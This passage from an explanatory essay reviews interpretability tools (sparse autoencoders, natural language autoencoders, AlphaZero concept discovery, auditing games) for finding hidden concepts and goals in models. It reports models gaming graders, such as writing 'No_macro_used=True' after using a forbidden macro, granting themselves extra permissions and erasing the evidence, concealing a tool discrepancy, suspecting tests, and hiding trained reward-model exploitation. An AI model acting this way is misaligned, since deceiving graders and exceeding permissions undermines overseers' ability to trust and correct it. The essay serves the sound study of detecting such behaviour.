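Suppose most discs differ from the average in size or brightness, but rarely in both. A disc at (1, 0) adds 1 unit of sparsity penalty if the dictionary has a direction for size. If the dictionary has only the two diagonal directions, the same disc needs about 0.71 of each, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours size and brightness over the diagonals. It can also favour a merged latent when two concepts often occur together, as with deception and the grader in the earlier toy example.

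Mathematicians have proved that SAEs can recover the right directions under certain conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where an activation almost never contains more than one concept. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the concepts are recoverable in principle if the number in each activation is capped and some other conditions hold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it is poorly understood whether real SAEs meet such conditions, and suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to find the best sparse sum.

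### Concepts that standard autoencoders miss

Whether an unsupervised method finds a concept also depends on where the concept's activations lie. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder can single out only concepts whose activations form a suitable shape. In a ReLU encoder, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's numbers passes a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

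A model might represent temperature as a single number, with 1 for cold, 2 for warm and 3 for hot. A latent that is active above 2.5 picks out hot, and one that is active below 1.5 picks out cold. No latent with a single threshold can pick out warm, because any threshold that includes 2 also includes either 1 or 3. Someone could infer warm when a latent active above 1.5 is on and another active above 2.5 is off, but would probably miss it when reading latents one at a time.

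Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two numbers per point. Each concept was a cluster of points, and the clusters lay at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner ones. They gave each latent an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU latents scored 1 on an outer concept but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. JumpReLU, a popular variant in which each latent has a learned threshold, had the same problem.

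An encoder that keeps the k largest latents can draw more flexible boundaries, but it did somewhat poorly on both concepts. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, although some concepts need more directions than others. In a second test, where the concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions, this encoder explained 80 percent of the variation within a concept only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

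The researchers then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer concept. On activations from an image model, its latents matched ten categories of photograph better than the other designs' latents did, and matched a few perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps.

SpaDE works best when concepts lie far apart, and it can split one concept into several overly specific latents. The tests used mutually exclusive concepts, but a language model can represent deception and a grader at the same time. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting a design to the data, and doubt that any single design is always best.

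Labels don't remove this limit, since a linear probe also has a flat boundary. But an investigator with labels for "warm" would see the probe fail and could try a classifier with a curved boundary. An SAE gives no such warning when it misses a concept. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they rebuild activations and how few latents they use. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by Hindupur and colleagues, explains that this doesn't show how well SAEs extract concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions in realistic synthetic data, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones. If an SAE has no latent for some goal, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model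 doesn't have the goal.

### When no existing word fits

Even if the dictionary contains the right latent, someone still has to describe it and may not have a suitable word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect this to hold even for concepts that seem shared.

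Hewitt and colleagues use the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single number in a network that OpenAI described in 2017. It matched human labels for positive and negative sentences reasonably well. The name encourages people to assume that it works like human sentiment in cases nobody has checked. They would give it a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered.

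Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary words may work for any concept, but think it would be cumbersome. People would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". Since a longer description may still work, the vocabulary problem is less serious for safety than the paper's title suggests. An investigator who finds a hidden goal can manage with a clumsy paragraph if it is accurate. A short, familiar word that is almost right could do more harm, because people may stop investigating.

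The researchers also tried learning a word from a model. They had Google's model Gemma write several answers to each request and score them itself. They then added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, so that using the word to ask for a "good" answer would produce the kind of answer Gemma had scored highly. Answers to "extremely good" prompts averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest.

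This tells us something about what earns a high score from Gemma. But the researchers began with a human concept, answer quality, and looked for the model's version of it, so the method refined a named concept rather than finding an unnamed one. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), shows how odd a model's own descriptions can be. Researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which few people would connect with brevity but which also influenced the model when used in a prompt.

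Automated naming has the same problem because it also relies on existing words. So does a natural language autoencoder, which was first trained on summaries written by a language model. A name can also fit the text well without revealing much about the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained one SAE normally and another whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. When a language model used the latents' names to guess which passages would activate them, it was right 90 percent of the time for the normal SAE and 88 percent for the restricted one. The restricted directions weren't fully random, since each could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Even so, an accurate name isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction.

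### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn a concept that they have no word for. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. It may have others that don't. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but this fell to 50 to 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or may store the familiar ones in a form that the tests didn't detect.

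Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar ones in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose with those along continuations it rated worse. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, on which the chosen continuation consistently scored higher (or lower, if the plan was to avoid something).
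3. They checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

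Nobody labelled these examples with a new concept, but comparing chosen continuations with rejected ones is much like building a steering vector, with AlphaZero's search sorting the examples. The original argument relied on the assumption that whoever sorts the examples must already have the concept. Here AlphaZero, the program under study, did the sorting and had the concept, so the researchers didn't need to have it.

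Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first tried a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
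| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined accuracy rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and stayed the same on 3.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still come out better.

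The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway. The researchers compared teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero with training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is hard to tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts.

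The researchers had trouble saying what the concepts were. They describe one as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, but admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common. They gave the grandmasters no names for the concepts. If the grandmasters did learn them, they learned them from examples, so people can sometimes use a discovery before they can describe it. This is unusually easy in chess, because a player's understanding can be checked against AlphaZero's answers. But an investigator who wants to stop a company from releasing a model has to explain what is wrong with it.

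### What survives of the original argument

The researchers also filtered AlphaZero's concepts, looking only for directions with few non-zero entries and dropping any that the earlier version couldn't learn. But neither requirement restricts the subject of a concept to, say, bishops or queens. The same is true of an SAE. A ReLU encoder can miss concepts because of their shape, but it can have latents for French, brackets or a watching grader even if its designers never thought of them. It is therefore still true that labelled methods restrict the subject of a search in a way that unsupervised methods don't.

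A wrong name is also easier to correct than a missing label. If someone names a latent "deception" and a colleague finds that it is also active on honest fiction, they can keep the latent and change the name. Investigators who never thought of graders have no label to correct. But someone still has to doubt the name and test it on passages where it might fail, the habit that Hewitt and colleagues want to encourage.

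An unsupervised method will not necessarily find every concept that is present. Researchers could miss fewer concepts by training several designs, since each misses different ones, but they would then have to decide which results to trust. Locatello and colleagues faced this problem when they trained more than 12,000 image models with six unsupervised methods. On average, the method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the known factors. The method and the main training setting together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point.

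"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. In one test, settings were chosen because they had worked well on a different dataset by a different measure. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one only 54.9 percent of the time. The models were not sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the figures may not carry over, but an SAE developer also needs a way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

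Known concepts can provide a partial test of a dictionary. If it has no latent for French, although the model handles French well and the training text contained plenty of it, the dictionary has probably missed other concepts too. Passing the test is less informative. A dictionary that recovers languages and sentiment is likely to be good at finding unnamed concepts that are about as common and have a similar shape, but it may miss a goal that the model represents rarely or in a different shape.

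## What unsupervised methods have found that no one was looking for

Researchers usually test discovery methods on model organisms, whose flaws they planted themselves. In a few cases, though, unsupervised methods have found something that nobody deliberately put into the model. To judge these cases, it helps to ask whether the investigators already had the concept, whether the method supplied it or someone used labels to pick it out, and whether other evidence confirmed the finding.

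### Names that a model recognises

If someone asks a language model about a basketball player who doesn't exist, it may admit that it doesn't know him, or it may invent a birthplace. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that influence which of these happens. They asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they scored every latent:

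separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

They calculated this score for each of the four types and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across them. It is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A matching latent for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma refuse almost 100 percent of questions about unknown entities, and even refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that latent's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

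These experiments are good evidence that the latents influence refusals. But the researchers already had the concept of known and unknown entities and found the latents by sorting entities into those two groups, so they could have trained a probe on the same labels. They learned that one latent works for players, films, cities and songs, but a probe trained on players and tested on songs might have shown this too.

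### A toxic persona

OpenAI's researchers relied less on labels when they studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They chose the narrow training, but nobody deliberately trained the model to misbehave more broadly. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared how active SAE latents were before and after such training, and steered the original model with individual latents to see which could make it misbehave. Latent number 10 had the strongest effect.

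To find out what this latent represents, the researchers looked at the texts that activate it most. In GPT-4o's pretraining data, these were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, the latent was most active on those that try to change the model's understanding of which character it is playing. They named it the "toxic persona" latent.

The researchers already had the concept of a toxic character, but they didn't have to guess that it would explain the misbehaviour, because they found the latent through the comparison and the steering before anyone named it. This is close to what Peng and colleagues mean by an unknown concept, a familiar idea that nobody knew was the answer. The steering confirms that the direction can cause misbehaviour, but not that "toxic persona" is the best description of it.

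Researchers can easily bring their expectations back in at the next step. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar comparison to rank latents and takes the 200 whose activity rose most in each subject. The researchers then chose among these by hand, prioritizing those with names about jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery. That is sensible for studying toxic personas, but it makes an unexpected cause easier to miss.

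### Hypotheses about headlines

Data analysts have a similar problem when they want to know why some texts succeed and others don't. Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts. They picked the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks, and had a language model name them. Each name serves as a hypothesis, for example that surprise attracts clicks. Peng and colleagues draw on their work on headlines.

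On real datasets, the SAE method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as either a topic model, which groups texts by subject, or methods that prompt a language model to propose hypotheses. It also used far less computing than the recent prompting methods. The analysts needed labels for the outcome but not for surprise, a concept the method supplied. Its hypotheses are easier to confirm than claims about a model's internal states, because anyone can check them on new headlines.

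### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly in words, so nobody has to work out what a latent means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation:

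h → text → ĥ

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. The verbaliser never receives the passage the studied model was processing. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the verbaliser's text must have carried information about the original.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, and in some early runs reconstruction improved while the text became garbled. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.

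Training then switches to reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

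variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking shape the starting point for training, even though no one labels the activations for a chosen concept. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much of that influence survives training. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start for a small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning removed it from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence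 that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor. Training can therefore remove irrelevant patterns from the warm start, although false statements were much harder to remove.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a rhyming couplet. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of a model from that part's input. The couplet's first line ended in "grab it", and at the end of that line the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme, before it had written any of the second line.

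Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. At the line break, the NLA's explanation kept mentioning a rabbit. They edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave them a steering vector:

v = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

When they added it at the line break with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". It wrote, for example, that the man's hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

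Planning ahead is an ordinary concept, and someone who suspected the model of doing it could have trained a probe to predict the next line's last word from the activation at the line break. The unsupervised tools revealed the specific word without anyone having to list possible rhymes. The finding is unusually well confirmed, because two different methods agree and editing the plan changed the poem.

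### Tracing Russian answers to bad training data

In the most convincing NLA case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In this conversation and four others, where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the eventual language long before the answer began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

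The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, despite very weak clues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original languages. They checked the data and found examples of this.

The answer itself pointed to Russian, but it gave the investigators less reason to suspect that the model was trying to guess the user's "real" language. That idea led them to the data. The data are independent evidence because they exist whether or not the NLA describes activations accurately. Training the model without those examples and seeing whether the switching stops would be an even stronger test.

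In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 had to report the result. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that number instead of the tool's result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of SAE latents supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer in advance, since latents for "ends with 91" were active while it was still reading the problem. That analysis gives less evidence about whether the model meant to deceive.

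### Unspoken thoughts about a grader

Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used a macro anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a separate investigation, in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic has also used NLAs to find cases where the later Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that the prompt never mentioned.

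Anyone who read the macro script carefully could have seen that the line was false, and might well have guessed why the model added it. Reward hacking was also already a named problem. The Opus 4.8 cases are stronger evidence for the value of an unsupervised method, because neither the prompt nor the answer would have led a reader to think about grading. But in those cases, most of the evidence for what the model was thinking comes from the explanations themselves.

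Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a toy problem to test whether such explanations track something that affects behaviour. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt shows that the model will be rewarded for even ones. Opus almost always gives an even number and doesn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of one token, built a steering vector from the edit and added it at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector.

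This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment in one respect. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but "penalized" isn't an odd number, so that explanation doesn't apply here. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

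Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The team looked for the same suspicion in Opus 4.6 answers that didn't mention it. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and had a language model check the NLA explanation for each token for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They counted an answer as showing test awareness if any of its 50 explanations contained such signs.

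By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of 16 percent on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 percent in conversations with real users.

The comparison with real use matters because the counting rule is generous. If the NLA wrongly suggested a test in one explanation out of 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 explanations would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, about 4.9 percent. In real use, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, though both were about designing evaluations. The rates of 16 and 26 percent are well above both figures, but a rate just over 5 percent is much less certain.

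Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. They steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

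The measure can also miss a lot of suspicion. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it found less than the model expressed openly. The 50 tokens came from answers thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations of tokens right next to an open remark about testing didn't mention it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

Evaluation awareness was already a named concept, and the researchers searched the explanations for it. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect it. They checked their unsupervised method with a labelled one, using steering vectors made from two matching prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested.

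### False details

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the passage the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the passage supported 64 percent of claims about its general theme, but only 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because such claims are more often true.

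In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They gave a language model only the explanation and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options. They also had it compare each claim in the explanation with the passage. The table gives percentages.

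| Model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 76.4 |

An explanation can evidently be very informative even when most of its claims fail this check. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation listed the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, which are all wrong but show that the passage was about somebody's real name.

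The last column probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the model itself. A correct statement that the model suspects it is being tested would count as unsupported if the passage doesn't mention that suspicion. But errors in the claims that researchers can check are a reason to doubt the rest.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly steady throughout training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. They replaced the usual reward with one based on how well an explanation helps remove noise from an activation. This lowered the share of unsupported claims to between 61 and 73 percent, compared with 78 to 84 percent for their ordinary NLAs, and kept most of the gain in information.

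Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly for the last 50 steps of training, with Claude scoring each explanation higher for true claims and lower for false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. When they used the reward throughout training instead, the NLA's explanations became vague. They would describe an event as "likely university setting", for example, which is hard to mark as wrong but not very informative.

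### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the text a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces can identify an activation but wrongly explain what it does, because training rewards text that lets the reconstructor find the right activation. Similarly, people in a village may all know which house someone means by "the haunted one", even if it isn't haunted.

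Zhang and Turner showed that this can happen in practice. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start, and trained the rest of the NLA as usual. Only 0.7 percent of the resulting NLA's claims were plausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with normal summaries. Even with normal summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

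They suggest that a few true details might be enough for reconstruction, since even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token explained 0.67 of the variance. The falsehoods might also vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can learn to decode. The experiment used one small model and much less data than Anthropic used, and the claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA are far more accurate. But that NLA explains only 0.61 of the variance, so a better reconstruction isn't a reliable sign of a truer explanation.

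Denamganaï (2026) tested this more directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the reconstructor to turn explanations back into activations. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own explanation produced a closer reconstruction than an explanation from another conversation. When the alternative was instead a copy of the same explanation with one claim changed to something false, the original produced the closer reconstruction only 60.2 percent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so chance could explain the difference from 50 percent. The test used only 35 cases and assumed that the original explanations were true, which they often aren't. It still suggests that the reconstructor is unreliable for checking individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) accordingly evaluates each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction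 as proof of the whole explanation.

Useful information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this down to east or west rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1, its average squared error is 2 with or without the explanation. With the explanation, if it guesses east, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The verbaliser therefore earns no extra reward for including this fact.

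Something similar may happen in real training. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations mention a plausible way of solving a maths problem and whether they reveal the historical period of a book. Results on both tests improved during the first 100 steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept getting better. An auditor might therefore do better with an NLA from earlier in training.

### What a reader could have learned from the text

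Even a true explanation of a model's activations may add little if it only describes the text the model read. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied earlier methods that turn activations into words. A language model that read only the original text did as well or better on datasets that several of those methods had used as tests. So a good score on these datasets doesn't show that a method has revealed anything beyond what could be inferred from the text.

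Bazzani and Mossing designed a harder test. They chose facts that would help a model predict the next word but that it may not have learned to report, such as a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen3 8B then guessed each fact twice, once from the text and once from NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. So the NLA revealed information that the model had but couldn't readily report.

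Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was considerably more accurate than Qwen when it simply read the text. An investigator studying a small model can therefore ask a larger one to read the same passage. This isn't possible for the most capable models, because there is no stronger model to ask.

They also gave Qwen 62 office tasks that it couldn't complete because some of the necessary information was missing, and kept the cases where it invented that information without saying so. Some explanations described the invented text with phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, about 1 percent of explanations were false alarms. But results varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

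*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares activation-based tools with a careful reading of transcripts. The researchers first built a black-box method that looks for surprising behaviour without being told what kind. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts. Claude reads the answers, picks out something unexpected and tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

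Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, the model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted".

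Nobody had named these causes beforehand, the method supplied them, and changing the prompt confirmed them. On all three questions, they do at least as well as most findings from SAEs and NLAs. The method can't find a suspicion that doesn't affect the answer, but it doesn't need access to the model's activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test the tools. An agent read a transcript and predicted whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after another Claude model had adjusted the instructions and settings overnight. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. NLA explanations included this causal link for only 0.6 percent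 of the changes that had an effect.

The result doesn't contradict the Russian case, where researchers used the explanations to form a hypothesis and then searched the training data for evidence. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a narrow task, and anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe the effect directly. But Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped investigators find flaws that researchers had planted through fine-tuning. Success with planted flaws may therefore not carry over to behaviour that arises on its own.

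## Finding planted goals with and without access to model internals

When researchers plant a flaw, they can count how often investigators find it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Some get tools for looking inside the model, while others can only chat with it or search its training data. Comparing their results shows whether finding an unexpected goal requires unsupervised interpretability or whether simpler methods are enough.

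### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known game began in 2025, when Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of its training. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to ones that could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

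To win, investigators had to find the goal behind these habits. Someone who asks for an omelette recipe may well notice that it includes chocolate, but that doesn't suggest that the model is trying to please a reward model. Three of the four human teams found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the early versions of the game depended crucially on access to the training data.

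People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its first ideas. The rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

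Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were key to the agents' wins, but their contributions were hard to separate. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, or that SAEs may learn only the concepts that appear often and directly in their training text.

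Either explanation weakens the case for unsupervised discovery. Although the SAE needed no labels, it apparently needed text that described the hidden goal. A developer who has such text can train an SAE on it, but searching the text directly takes much less work.

### The same game with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in 2026 to test whether investigators could win without those documents. They trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text. The investigating agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent won if its report established that the target model contained knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

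Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but agents that used the SAE didn't find the idea that connected these biases.

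Here an unsupervised method found something that chatting with the model hardly ever revealed. The NLA's training text didn't mention the Oxford paper, but the NLA started from the model's weights, which already contained whatever the model had learned from the documents.

The researchers also knew which layer to examine. Earlier work had located a reward-model-bias feature just before the middle of the model, so they trained the NLA there. The output of an NLA trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Investigators who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers, and training an NLA for each one takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors.

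A win rate of 13 percent is also low for a single run. Five independent runs would contain at least one win about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), but someone would still have to identify the correct report.

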